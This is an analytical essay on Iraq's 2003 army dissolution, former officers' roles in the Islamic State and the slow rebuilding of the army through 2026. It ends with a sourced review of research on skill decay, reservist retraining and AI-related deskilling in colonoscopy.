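The Islamic State is the standard example of dismissed officers returning as enemies. The Independent reported that almost all its leaders were former Iraqi officers. Hassan and Weiss (2015), in *Islamic State, the offspring of Saddam*, claim more narrowly that most of its top decision-makers had served in Saddam's military or security services. Richard Barrett of the Soufan Group, an intelligence firm, told PBS that the capture of Mosul in 2014 showed the planning and discipline of people with prior training.

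The case depends heavily on a few named individuals. In *The Islamic State's Department of Soldiers*, Whiteside, Elallame and colleagues (2021) trace the group's military commanders through captured documents and other archives. Brookings' *Who's Who* (2014) gives short biographies of the group's leaders.

| Name | Post in the group | Earlier career | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haji Bakr | Head of the military council from 2011 | Staff colonel | Whiteside and colleagues |
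| Abu Abdulrahman al-Bilawi | Commander who planned the capture of Mosul | Army officer | Whiteside and colleagues |
| Abu Muhannad al-Suwaydawi | Commander who planned the Abu Ghraib prison break of 2013 | Lieutenant colonel, air defense intelligence | Whiteside and colleagues; PBS |
| Abu Muslim al-Turkmani | Deputy leader for Iraq | Lieutenant colonel, special forces | Brookings |
| Abu Ali al-Anbari | Deputy leader, later head of finance | Religion teacher, often misreported as a general | al-Tamimi |

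Such lists can be unreliable. Anbari, the last entry, served in the military under Saddam only as a conscript. Al-Tamimi also found that Abu Ayman al-Iraqi, supposedly a former intelligence officer, had studied English at Mosul University. Whiteside and colleagues treat that name as an alias of al-Suwaydawi, so specialists still disagree about who some of these men were.

Whiteside (2017), in *A Pedigree of Terror*, offers the strongest challenge to the view that former regime officers took over the Islamic State. He used captured documents and the group's press releases since 2003. He accepts that former regime members held visible posts after 2010, but argues that veterans of the wider jihadist movement monopolized the political, economic, religious and media posts, and decided who could join and what the strategy would be. The order in which the group's military leaders took office supports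 him. Its first two ministers of war were an Egyptian and a Moroccan, and Haji Bakr, a former Iraqi army officer, took over military affairs only in 2011, eight years after the army was dissolved.

Orton (2017), in *One More Time on Saddam and the Islamic State*, largely agrees with Whiteside that the group recruited former regime members early for their military experience. But he says Whiteside's conclusion that these men mattered little to the group's security and counterintelligence is contested. Al-Turkmani's role also does not seem to have been purely military, since he governed the group's Iraqi provinces while running its army.

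Some of these officers may have been jihadists before they lost their jobs. In *A Response to Criticism* (2015), Orton argues that the most important ones had turned to Islamism during Saddam's Faith Campaign, a program to promote religion. They joined Zarqawi's group in 2003 and 2004, when it was small and led by foreigners, although men who only wanted power back could have joined larger insurgent groups. The South China Morning Post's *Former Saddam-era officials brought expertise that has propelled rise of Islamic State* describes one such officer, Major Taha Taher al-Ani, who was already known as a hardliner at the army's artillery school in the 1990s.

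Orton's main example, Haji Bakr, is doubtful because Whiteside and colleagues name him as one of two commanders who were not influential members from 2004. Al-Tamimi rejects the emphasis on the Faith Campaign and blames the invasion and occupation for galvanizing jihadism. He also points to American prisons, where jihadists could indoctrinate other inmates. Several of the future commanders spent time in Camp Bucca.

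For an officer who already held jihadist beliefs in May 2003, Bremer's order removed the job and the chain of command that might have restrained him. In *Heirs of Zarqawi or Saddam?*, Tønnessen takes a plausible middle position and sees the Islamic State as growing out of the Iraqi faction of Zarqawi's organization and other local networks, including the Baath Party. Zeidel found in *The Dawa'ish* that Iraqis formed a large majority of the group's commanders at every level, though most Iraqis had never been officers.

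Even on Whiteside's account, a handful of former officers gave the group much of its ability to plan large operations. They still had this skill a decade after their dismissal because they had spent much of that time fighting, while colleagues living on stipends got no such practice. The group's training staff also adapted manuals from the old Iraqi army, replacing words such as "commander" with "amir".

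### Who could still return after one, five and ten years

In the spring of 2004, a year after the dissolution, the state could have found most of its career soldiers, because it had their names and ranks and they collected stipends at the bank every quarter. Whether they would serve again was less certain, as the brigade in Fallujah had shown. The stipend list also left out the security men whom the occupation refused to pay.

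By 2008 the remaining pool was smaller and harder to sort. Some officers had rejoined the army, and some had switched sides from the insurgency. Others were in Syria, in American prisons or still fighting. If the pool had shrunk by an illustrative 8 percent a year, about two thirds of it would have been left.

Age would have made the remaining men less useful. A conscript of 20 in 2003 was 30 in 2013, still young enough to serve but in need of training almost from the beginning. A captain of 30 was 40 and had missed the decade when he would have learned to command a battalion. A colonel of 48 was close to retirement. Bremer told ADST that three successive Iraqi governments continued the payments to former officers, so the state could probably still locate many men who were no longer of use to it.

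Rivals could also reduce the pool of former officers. In July 2014, a month after Mosul fell, Sunni militants who had helped capture the city rounded up as many as 60 former senior officers and other former Baathists there, according to a Reuters report that PBS cites.

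## Rebuilding the Iraqi army from 2003 to the present

The occupation authorities began building a new army while the dismissed officers looked for work or waited for stipends. The new army had nearly 200,000 soldiers on paper within about eight years. Finding people to lead them took much longer, and in June 2014 a far smaller enemy routed several of the army's divisions within days.

### A small army and a smaller team

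The original plan was for 40,000 soldiers, about a tenth of the old strength. In July 2003, White's *The New Iraqi Army* (2003) described a force of three infantry divisions of 12,000 each to guard the borders and important installations, with another 4,000 people in headquarters and support. Estimates of the time needed ranged from two to three years. White, a retired American intelligence analyst, pointed out that Iran had about 520,000 military personnel and Turkey 515,000. He also expected the main threats to the new government to come from inside Iraq, yet the planners had given the army no role in internal security.

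Paul Eaton, an American major general, was assigned to build the new Iraqi army. Davis (2005), who interviewed Eaton, reports in *Building the Iraqi Army* that he learned of the job by telephone on 9 May 2003, the day Bremer sent Rumsfeld the first draft of the dissolution order. Eaton reached Iraq on 13 June. *Hard Lessons* (2009), a history by SIGIR, the American inspector general for Iraq reconstruction, records that he had five staff members and a budget of $173 million, and that his only real guidance was a 24-page slide presentation. He planned to start training recruits on 1 August.

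Eaton's team grew but never filled more than 45 percent of its posts while he led it. The American armed services sent him individuals instead of trained units, and a navy clerk from a submarine trained Iraqi infantry. Rumsfeld wanted to spare American troops, so the contractor Vinnell did most of the early training under a $48 million contract. Vinnell had trained four battalions by March 2004. Eaton told Davis that contractors could teach skills but were the wrong people to turn civilians into soldiers.

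Cancelling all ranks soon caused trouble. Eaton wanted 45 former lieutenant colonels for the new officer corps because they would be experienced but still junior enough to retrain. They refused to serve without their old rank and pay, so he dismissed them and looked for majors instead.

As violence grew that summer, Rumsfeld halved the time allowed for building the army. The new target was 27 battalions by September 2004, up from nine in the first year under the earlier plan. Jordan agreed to train 1,500 Iraqi officers in two groups. Then Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, suspended $250 million for construction, which delayed two division bases by three months. The officers finished their courses in Jordan by June 2004, but they had no soldiers to command or barracks to report to, and some went on leave. Eaton's rule was "add a room, add a squad," because the availability of buildings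 limited how fast the army could grow in the first year.

### The collapse of April 2004

American field commanders couldn't wait for the new army, so they raised a local force, the Iraqi Civil Defense Corps. They began with six battalions in July 2003. By April 2004 the corps had 45 battalions and 36,000 members, almost as many as the planners had wanted for the entire army.

That month Sunni insurgents attacked in Fallujah, Ramadi and other cities, and the Mahdi Army, the militia of the Shia cleric Muqtada al-Sadr, rose up in Najaf and Baghdad. Up to 12,000 members of the corps, a third of the total, deserted between 2 and 16 April. SIGIR gives desertion rates of 30 percent in the northeast, 49 percent in Baghdad and 82 percent in the west. The police lost nearly 3,000 people in a week. Some members of the security forces abandoned their posts and helped the insurgents, and others mutinied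 when they came under fire.

The new army had similar problems, and one of its battalions refused to join the fighting in Fallujah. *Muddling Through* (Denn, 2017), a study by an American officer whose battalion had served in Mosul, reports Eaton's explanation that recruits had joined to defend Iraq against foreign enemies and nobody had told them they might have to fight other Iraqis. Low skill also contributed. Of the roughly 200,000 people then serving in the security forces, including the police, no more than 5,000 (2.5 percent) were fully trained and equipped.

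American officials had been announcing much more encouraging numbers. Colin Powell complained that the Pentagon "kept inventing numbers of Iraqi Security Forces" and that the total would jump by 20,000 in a week. Rumsfeld blamed changes in how his department counted. Headcounts from these years are counts of names on a list, and they are a poor guide to how many people would turn up or fight.

### Ten divisions, then thirteen

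In June 2004, as the occupation authorities handed sovereignty to an Iraqi government, General David Petraeus took charge of a much larger command that trained both the army and the police. He first reconsidered the purpose of the forces, which was now counterinsurgency inside Iraq. The command therefore planned for ten divisions instead of three and absorbed the remains of the Civil Defense Corps. By late spring 2005, small teams of American advisers were living with almost every Iraqi brigade.

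The enlarged forces had an early success in January 2005, when they guarded 5,200 polling stations as more than eight million Iraqis voted. This one-day task was easier than holding a city, however. Equipment supplies lagged behind training, and SIGIR found that logistical support did not exist.

Recruitment peaked during the civil war between Sunni and Shia armed groups. In 2007 the army took in 14,000 men every five weeks, according to Gaub. At that rate it could have recruited about 200,000 men, equal to its eventual total strength, in sixteen or seventeen months. Yet Dempsey, who had run the training command after Petraeus, told Congress that the forces were still too small, and planners raised the target to thirteen divisions by the end of 2008.

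The army's first large operations with limited American support came that year, when it moved against Shia militias in Basra and in Sadr City, a district of Baghdad. SIGIR counted these as successes and noted that attacks nationwide fell to their lowest level since 2003. But Anthony Cordesman, a defense analyst whom Denn cites, wrote that hundreds and perhaps thousands of men had deserted in Basra and given their weapons to the militias, and he accused the Pentagon of misleading Congress about the army's progress. Both accounts can be true, because after five years of rebuilding the army could win operations with American help but could not yet be relied on to hold together.

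### Why officers were the bottleneck

The army could recruit soldiers quickly, but each new batch needed leaders. Iraq took in 14,000 men every five weeks, which by the American standard of 1942 would have required a new cadre of about 1,400 people ten times a year. The need was smaller to the extent that recruits replaced losses in existing units.

In 2008 the army had filled 73 percent of its officer posts and 69 percent of its NCO posts, but these rates make it look stronger than it was. The academies were turning out lieutenants, so most of the empty officer posts were probably more senior. Dempsey said that producing senior officers "simply can't be done overnight", so his command had relied heavily on recalling and retraining former officers.

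Two of Gaub's figures, taken together, show how much the new army relied on officers from the old one. If 73 percent of officer posts were filled and 70 percent of officers had served under Saddam Hussein, then new officers held only about 22 percent of the posts (0.73 × 0.30). This is a rough estimate, because the two figures may not describe exactly the same date. It suggests that five years of American money and training had produced less than a quarter of the officers Iraq needed. Veterans of the old army, whom the new army had begun recalling in large numbers after 2005, held the rest of the filled posts.

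Recalled officers filled the senior posts, but they did not fit easily into the new army. Most of those ranked colonel or above were Sunnis who had trained in an army shaped by the Baath Party and Soviet methods. They expected strict hierarchy, used artillery heavily and rarely welcomed criticism from below. The junior officers were younger and at least half were Shia, and their American trainers had taught them to make more decisions themselves.

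The army did little to bring the two groups together. Its two colleges for senior officers opened only in 2011, and the defense college had 30 students, few of them high-ranking officers. Many older officers also distrusted the politicians they served and felt humiliated by the dissolution. Gaub concludes that they failed to pass on their expertise and institutional memory to the new government.

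### The ministry and the money

The occupation authorities had planned to open a new Defense Ministry in April 2005. When Washington decided to hand over sovereignty in June 2004, they had to open it a year earlier, so they built it in six months.

Former officers, mostly Sunnis, filled a third of the new defense ministry's civilian posts and almost all the top military ones, according to SIGIR. None of them had run a ministry under civilian control. New leaders got three weeks of training in Washington. The occupation authorities chose the defense minister without consulting Iraqi politicians because they feared accusations of favoritism, and this left Iraqi leaders feeling that the ministry was not theirs.

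Petraeus recalled that in June 2004 the defense ministry amounted to "about five guys with cell phones and a couple of old generals." The American embassy was responsible for advising it for the next year but made little progress. The training command took over in October 2005 and sent 68 advisers. General James Dubik, who led the command in 2007 and 2008, found that combat units grew much faster than the ministry could learn to manage them. He later wrote that an army in a failed state might need a generation before it could sustain itself. Citing SIGIR's final assessment, Denn reports that the ministry still lacked important logistics and intelligence capabilities when American forces left at the end of 2011.

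Lack of money does not explain the difficulty of rebuilding Iraq's forces, since the United States had spent more than $19 billion on training and equipping the country's soldiers and police by the fourth year. *More Questions Than Answers*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a House committee studied the results for three months and still could not assess what the forces could do, because the Pentagon had not supplied useful information.

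The American total had reached $24.33 billion by SIGIR's final audit, as Denn cites it, including buildings for the Defense and Interior Ministries. That is about 140 times Eaton's first budget. *Learning From Iraq*, the audit report, also gives a figure of more than $25 billion, which covers money committed to the forces. American trainers expected Iraq to have spent almost $16 billion of its own by the end of 2009, not counting soldiers' pay. The money paid for recruits, vehicles and bases, but it could not provide officers with ten years of service.

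### The collapse at Mosul

Seven months before the American withdrawal, Barak Salmoni, a political scientist who had worked in Iraq with American forces, wrote in *Responsible Partnership* (2011) that the Iraqi army could fight insurgents locally but could not defend the country. He warned that it would struggle to retake strongly held insurgent positions without help, and might take too long to stop a large uprising. He wanted up to 10,000 American troops to stay for several more years.

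American commanders had wanted to keep 14,000 to 16,000 troops in Iraq, but the American and Iraqi governments could not agree on the troops' legal status, and nearly all American troops left by the end of 2011. The embassy office that took over support for the Iraqi military had 118 military personnel and nine civilian officials, along with local staff and contractors.

The Islamic State attacked Mosul early on 6 June 2014. According to Denn, its fighters came in pickup trucks and hoped to hold one neighborhood for a few hours. When the outer defenses gave way, the group sent in hundreds more men. By the evening of 9 June, most of the western half of the city had fallen and an Iraqi division in the eastern half was deserting. About 1,500 attackers had beaten a garrison that numbered almost 25,000 on paper. The group then advanced to within 95 miles of Baghdad.

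Many of those 25,000 soldiers and police were "ghost soldiers", men whom commanders kept on the rolls and who drew pay but did not report for duty. The commonly quoted ratio of fifteen defenders to each attacker includes them. But even if half the garrison was missing, the defenders still outnumbered the attackers by about eight to one, so absent soldiers cannot fully explain the defeat.

The army's leadership had deteriorated under Maliki. Iraq had been through six coups and countercoups since 1932, and he feared another. He practiced *coup-proofing*, which means organizing a force so that it cannot overthrow the ruler, often making it less able to fight. He ran the army through his own Office of the Commander in Chief, which had no legal basis, and telephoned orders directly to officers in the field. Regional headquarters under loyal generals reported to him instead of the Defense Ministry.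 He also appointed officers with little or no military experience to inform on their colleagues, and sidelined experienced commanders.

Gaub finds that these measures left the army unable to stage a coup, as Maliki wanted, but also unable to fight a large battle. Its commanders had learned to wait for his instructions.

Sectarian appointments made matters worse. Political parties divided officer posts among Shia Arabs, Sunni Arabs and Kurds. The army promoted Shia officers quickly to correct the old Sunni dominance, and one colonel said some Sunni colleagues pretended to be Shia. Troops in Mosul also served among a mostly Sunni population that had little reason to trust Maliki's government. But recruiting locals did not guarantee loyalty, since mainly Shia units had collapsed in mainly Shia Basra in 2008.

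American decisions also contributed. Denn argues that the United States built an army for manning checkpoints and protecting neighborhoods, which left it vulnerable to a fast-moving attack. It also concentrated on combat units and neglected the schools, supply organizations and ministry that would have to sustain them after the Americans left. Denn thinks this neglect mattered most, while Gaub mostly blames the relationship between Maliki and his generals.

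The dissolution of 2003 helped cause several of these weaknesses. It left the army short of experienced officers and dependent on foreign advisers, and it created a new ministry too weak to stop Maliki from bypassing it. But the dissolution cannot have been enough to cause the collapse. The same army had performed better in 2008, before Maliki tightened his control and while American troops were still there. The pre-2003 army also tended to collapse against skilled opponents, and according to an article in World Politics Review, its officers normally ran first.

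Dissolution most plausibly produced a fragile army, which later choices broke. Corruption and coup-proofing could also have ruined an army that had never been disbanded, though it would have started with more experienced officers and a stronger ministry. Nobody can say how much longer such an army would have held Mosul.

### The Counter Terrorism Service

The Counter Terrorism Service, which commands Iraq's special operations units, did far better than the regular army. It held together in 2014 and led the fighting to retake Ramadi, Fallujah and Mosul. Like the army, it was built after the invasion. American special forces began building its first units within a year, chose volunteers from different communities, put them through demanding selection courses and fought beside them for years.

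Its record shows that a country can produce excellent troops within a decade of dissolving its army. The record also complicates the argument about coup-proofing, because Maliki controlled these units even more closely than he controlled the army. He moved their headquarters from the Defense Ministry to his own office and used them against political opponents. Iraqis called them the "Fedayeen Maliki", after Saddam's militia. A prime minister's close control evidently does not ruin a force if he still wants it to be able to fight and lets it keep its standards.

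The service was hard to copy on a large scale because it relied on rejecting many applicants and spending years training those who passed. It had around 10,000 members, about a twentieth of the army's strength on paper. Its losses were also hard to replace, since each new member had to go through the same slow selection and training. American officials put its battle losses in Mosul at about 40 percent.

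### Recovery and the army today

In September 2014, three months after Mosul fell, Dempsey judged that only about half of Iraq's combat brigades would make reliable partners. Haider al-Abadi became prime minister that month. The authorities abolished Maliki's military office, dismissed more than 300 officers and pardoned lower-ranking deserters who agreed to return. American-led training resumed on a large scale. By the end of 2017, Iraq and its allies had defeated the Islamic State in the country, as Al-Monitor's *US-led coalition ends mission in Iraq* (2026) recounts.

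This second rebuilding took about three years. The army had suffered a severe defeat, but it still existed as an institution. Its ranks remained valid, its academies stayed open and its surviving units could take deserters back. Coalition aircraft, advisers and militias that fought alongside the army also helped greatly, so the comparison with 2003 makes the army's own recovery look stronger than it was. Even so, the comparison supports the view that an army recovers faster from a collapse if it is not disbanded.

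Foreign forces were still in Iraq in 2025, eight years after the victory over the Islamic State, to help fight what remained of the group. *US forces exiting Iraq after 2 decades, leaving opening for Iran* (Rasheed, 2026) reports that the coalition ended its mission in September 2026 and that the last American troops were due to leave their bases by the 30th. The United States considers Iraqi and Kurdish forces able to lead the fight against terrorism. Experts consulted for *Can Iraq contain its security threats after the US coalition's withdrawal?* (Edwards, 2026) agreed that the Iraqis could counter the Islamic State, but they saw gaps in intelligence, air defense and border security.

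Iraq's government also lacks a monopoly on force. Militias backed by Iran have kept their weapons, partly on the grounds that foreign troops were in the country. Aldroubi and Mahmoud (2026) report in *Iraq prepares for new chapter after US troop withdrawal* that their disarmament is due to finish in June 2027. If disarmament fails, Iraq will still have armed groups that the army may be unable to confront.

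### How long each milestone took

The table counts from the dissolution order of May 2003.

| Milestone | Time taken | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 36,000 people in a local force | 11 months | A third deserted that same month |
| Major operations with limited American support | about 5 years | The army fought in Basra and Sadr City in 2008, with many desertions |
| 193,421 people in the army | about 8 years | Official count for June 2011, including an unknown number of ghost soldiers |
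| Officer and NCO posts filled | at least 15 years | A forecast made in 2008 |
| Survival under a major attack | not achieved after 11 years | Four divisions collapsed in 2014 |
| Defeat of that attacker with foreign help | about 14 years | The Islamic State lost its territory in Iraq in 2017 |
| Defense without coalition troops | more than 23 years | The first real test began in autumn 2026 |

War slowed the rebuilding, because insurgents attacked recruits and the Americans sent half-trained units into battle. A country rebuilding in peace might move faster. But Iraq also had advantages that few countries could count on, including a foreign army to protect it, more than $24 billion in American money, and thousands of former officers still young enough to return.

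## How fast individual skills fade and how fast they return

When the new Iraqi army began recalling large numbers of former officers after 2005, many had been out of uniform for years. The usefulness of such officers depends partly on *skill decay*, the loss of proficiency through lack of practice. Researchers can measure it by testing people on their first day back, by timing how long they take to retrain to their old standard, or by testing them when they are exhausted, frightened or under fire.

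These measures can give very different results. A former army engineer might fail to lay a mine correctly at first, do it perfectly after an hour with an instructor, and then fumble it under fire. A government with a month's warning cares mostly about relearning time, while one facing a riot that evening has to rely on the skills people still have. When Wisher, Kern and colleagues (1994) reviewed the research for *Reacquisition of Skills by Combat Engineers Mobilized From the Individual Ready Reserve*, they found little evidence for or against the intuitive assumption that a badly decayed skill takes longer to relearn.

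### The Gulf War recall of 1991

The US Army had an unusual chance to study the question in January 1991, during the Gulf War, when it recalled members of its Individual Ready Reserve. These people have left active service or a reserve unit, but their contracts still oblige them to return if called. They belong to no unit, and most do no training. The army had never before forced them to return, and it took only those who had left within the previous twelve months.

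*The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation DESERT STORM* (Evans, 1992) summarizes the U.S. Army's main study of skill decay in these reservists, which used test scores from about 6,400 soldiers. Written job knowledge faded mostly within six months of leaving the service and then leveled off. Weapons skill held mostly steady for ten months before it declined. Neither skill therefore faded with a constant half-life. Because everyone in the study had left so recently, it does not show how far weapons skill eventually falls.

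Some soldiers forgot much less than others, and the best predictor was their scores on the army's skill tests while still serving. Scores on the pre-enlistment aptitude test also predicted how much written knowledge they kept, but not how well they shot. Tank crews and combat engineers lost more than infantrymen, mechanics and supply staff. Soldiers also judged their own rustiness well, so an army short of time could learn something useful by asking them.

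Evans followed one company of 241 infantrymen through ten days of refresher training at Fort Benning, Georgia. Most showed little decay in their basic skills. In a short-range exercise with a light machine gun, 89 percent met the standard, and they averaged 26 hits out of a possible 39, compared with 22 for recent recruits. With the rifle, 88 percent adjusted their sights within the 18 rounds allowed. However, the soldiers took these tests on the fifth and sixth days of the course, so their scores reflect both the skills they had retained and the instruction they had just received.

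The company was also unusually experienced. A third of its soldiers whose records Evans sampled held a badge for infantry combat, mostly earned in the 1989 American invasion of Panama, compared with 9 percent in the other companies.

The same men did badly on the army's fitness test. Only 51 percent of those who attempted all three events passed. The test began at five in the morning in near-freezing weather, and most of the men Evans talked to had slept about four hours. Several admitted aiming for the minimum score. Soldiers who resented the recall scored on average 18 points lower than the rest, out of a possible 300, mostly because of the two-mile run. Resentment made no measurable difference to their shooting. An unwilling soldier's fitness score therefore partly reflects his low motivation, which training may not fix.

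Terry, Evans and colleagues surveyed 2,641 of the recalled infantrymen for *The Mobilization of Individual Ready Reserve (IRR) Infantrymen During Operation Desert Storm* (1992). The men had been out of active service for six months on average. About 60 percent felt negative about being called up, and almost half thought they would be ready for combat. Given a choice, 76 percent would have gone back to their old units. The US Army could have offered them that choice, but Iraq's old units no longer existed.

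### Five days of retraining after years away

The Gulf War studies covered people who had been out for a year at most. To learn about longer gaps, the army invited reservists to a mobilization exercise at Fort Leonard Wood, Missouri, in 1993. The 126 volunteers had been off active duty for anywhere from seven months to more than ten years. They were 99 combat engineers, who lay and remove mines and handle explosives, and 27 carpenters and masons.

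Wisher and colleagues analyzed 76 of the engineers. Half had served at least one full tour of active duty, and the other half had been on active duty only for three to nine months of entry training before joining part-time units.

The volunteers took a written test, then trained for five days from 4:30 a.m. to 10 p.m. in shooting, general soldiering and 18 engineering tasks. Afterward they took a second written test with different questions. The share of engineers who scored at least 70 percent on the engineering questions, which the researchers counted as proficient, rose from 38 to 63 percent. Average scores on subjects the course did not cover stayed at 48 percent, so the gain came from the training rather than from practice at taking tests.

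After the course, 75 percent of the engineers who had served full tours were proficient, compared with 53 percent of those who had only entry training. Aptitude mattered at least as much as having served a full tour. The table covers the 70 engineers whose aptitude scores were available.

| Service and aptitude score | Soldiers | Proficient before | Proficient after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tour, upper half | 18 | 78% | 100% |
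| Full tour, lower half | 18 | 44% | 50% |
| Entry training only, upper half | 12 | 25% | 83% |
| Entry training only, lower half | 22 | 9% | 36% |

Experience made the biggest difference before the course. About 61 percent of the engineers with full tours were still proficient when they arrived, compared with about 15 percent of the others. This fits a common finding that people keep a skill longer if they continue practicing it well after they first get it right.

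High scorers with only entry training gained the most, but it isn't clear how much of this was relearning. Quick learners might have picked up much of the material in five days even if they had never seen it before, and the study had no group of complete beginners to compare them with.

The practical tests show most clearly that soldiers can perform poorly after a gap yet relearn quickly. Before each lesson, instructors offered an immediate test to anyone who thought he could still do the task. Very few tried, and they generally failed. After a demonstration and a short practice session, the engineers who had served full tours did 85 percent of their tasks perfectly without help, and those who had only entry training did 81 percent. These men would have been of little use for laying a minefield on the first morning, but they would have made a useful platoon by the end of the week.

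Some of this recovery may have been shallow. Soldiers who needed a lot of prompting to complete the practical tasks also tended to do poorly on the written test afterwards. Wisher and colleagues doubted that those men could repeat the tasks later without being taught again.

### Whether time away matters

The finding that attracted most attention was that time away had no systematic effect. The researchers found no significant differences between engineers who had been off active duty for up to two years, two to four years, and more than four years, whether in test scores before the course, gains from it, or practical performance. They concluded that the army was wrong to plan its recalls by time away alone and should look first at whether someone had completed a full tour, then at aptitude, and then at years since leaving.

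This is good advice for choosing whom to call first, but it is weaker evidence that skills survive a decade of disuse. Only about 17 of the engineers had been off active duty for more than eight years. Those with only entry training had since served in part-time units, and the researchers could not establish how much they had practiced there, so their time since active duty was not the same as time without practice. A separate statistical analysis in the same report did find a link between months away and written scores after the course.

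Some of the smaller comparisons also suggest a decline. Among high scorers with entry training only, the share of tasks done perfectly fell from 98 percent in the group that had left most recently to 87 percent in the group that had been away longest. Carpenters and masons who had been out for more than four years scored about nine points lower than the others, both before and after training. These groups were too small to prove that skills declined, but the differences are a reason not to read "no significant effect" as "no effect". It is safer to conclude that time away mattered less than aptitude and original experience.

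Other differences also limit how directly the results apply to a dissolved army. Everyone in the exercise had volunteered. The tasks were basic ones that soldiers can learn as a fixed series of steps, and Wisher and colleagues warned against extending the findings to other kinds of skill. Nobody had to command a company or plan an operation, skills that officers acquire over years of promotion.

The volunteers also returned to a working army. Fort Leonard Wood had classrooms, practice mines, written standards for each task and about one instructor for every six soldiers. Retraining took five days with all of that in place. In Iraq in 2003 much of it was missing, so soldiers could wait much longer for a place on a course than the course itself would take.

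The American military still plans to retrain people in this way. A March 2026 policy on the Individual Ready Reserve requires each service to prepare refresher courses and track who might need them, according to Nieberg (2026) in *Pentagon calls Individual Ready Reserve a 'mobilization asset' in new policy*. The army's part of this reserve has shrunk from nearly 450,000 people in 1994 to 76,000.

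Jobs also change, so a soldier may still remember how to do one that no longer exists. Steve Minyard, a former Pentagon adviser, told Nieberg that the reserve probably contains few drone operators, because the field is new, but may well contain people who can pilot landing craft that the army has since given up.

### Teams and pilots

An army needs people who can work together, but researchers know much less about how teams lose their skills than about how individuals do. When Arthur, Naber and colleagues (2024) searched for papers on skill decay published since 2012, they found 67 about individuals and three about teams. For their own experiment, reported in *A Comparison of Individual and Team Skill Acquisition, Retention (Decay), and Reacquisition*, they put 81 students into 27 teams of three. The students learned a computer simulation in which they rescued survivors from a burning oil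 rig and shut off its valves. Each student played it alone, controlling all the boats, helicopters and rig workers, and also in a team, where each member controlled one type. They trained for five hours over two days and came back an average of 73 days later.

Individual scores had dropped from 141 to 86, a loss of 39 percent. Team scores had dropped from 279 to 211, or 24 percent, but the loss varied with how the return session began. Teams that played together first lost 45 percent of their earlier score, while teams whose members first played one ten-minute round alone lost only 15 percent. The solo round made each member practice everyone's job, which probably helped them anticipate one another. Team practice did not help individuals in the same way.

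Both individuals and teams ended the two-hour return session with higher scores than they had reached in training. This is encouraging for people who once learned to work together, but every team in the experiment got the same three members back, which a dissolved army can seldom arrange. Only ten of the teams played together first, and the students risked nothing worse than a low score. Arthur and colleagues also cite earlier experiments with teams controlling a simulated drone, in which coordination declined within ten weeks and then recovered quickly. In those experiments, the way members interacted explained more of the decline than individual competence did.

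Results from professionals are harder to interpret. Holt, Schreiber and colleagues (2011), in *Examining Operational Skill Decay*, gave F-16 pilots five days of simulated air combat and tested them again three or six months later. The 72 pilots who completed the study flew in teams of four and averaged 930 hours in the aircraft. The researchers found no significant change in the most important results, such as how many enemy aircraft the pilots stopped and how many of their own they lost.

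The pilots had kept flying in the meantime, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if they stopped. Some of the detailed measures also don't follow the pattern that forgetting would produce. Pilots who returned after three months spent 42 percent more time dangerously close to enemy aircraft than at the end of training, while those who returned after six months spent 52 percent less. Holt and colleagues suspected that skills had decayed, but that experience and continued practice had limited the losses and the study was too small to detect them.

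The reason for the study was that pilots on long, uneventful patrols may get less useful practice than they would in training at home. The same concern is relevant to any force that stays in being without much to do. A guard who has spent five years watching a quiet gate may have had hardly any practice at handling an attack.

### When a machine does the work

People can also lose a skill while still in the job if a machine takes over the work that kept them in practice, which researchers call *deskilling*. Airline pilots were an early concern because autopilots and flight computers handle most of a normal flight. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they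 rarely practiced. They had more trouble with the thinking that the computers normally did for them, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed.

That result suggests that people who supervise machines may keep their physical skills longer than their judgment. It comes from a small group of pilots, who are tested regularly, so it may understate the decline in people who are not tested.

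More recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 four clinics in Poland introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. The same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced.

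Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients, a relative drop of about a fifth. The margin of error puts the drop between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Marcin Romańczyk, who helped run the study, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he thought overreliance on the AI was partly to blame.

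The study cannot establish that cause. It compared two periods, and patients in the second had a median age three years lower, which would tend to lower the detection rate, while more of them were men, which would tend to raise it. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that might have changed between autumn and winter. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might explain the findings.

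There are two more reasons for caution. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. The Hospitalist, a medical news publication, also quotes the researchers as saying that the decline was larger in clinics that started with higher detection rates. Deskilling could produce that pattern, but so could chance, because a clinic that has an unusually good three months will usually do less well in the next three.

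For a time this was almost the only direct evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning, found no other study that had directly measured deskilling. In June 2026, a larger trial in Norway reached a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of five millimeters or more.

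| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' detection rates hardly changed at any stage. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Some of that gain seemed to remain after the AI was removed, but it disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors had below-average detection rates from the start and did fewer than 30 examinations each in the last stage, which raised the group's average. The trial therefore found no sign that the doctors had lost skill or learned anything lasting from the AI, though the small numbers make the result for the inexperienced group less certain. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and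 colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors.

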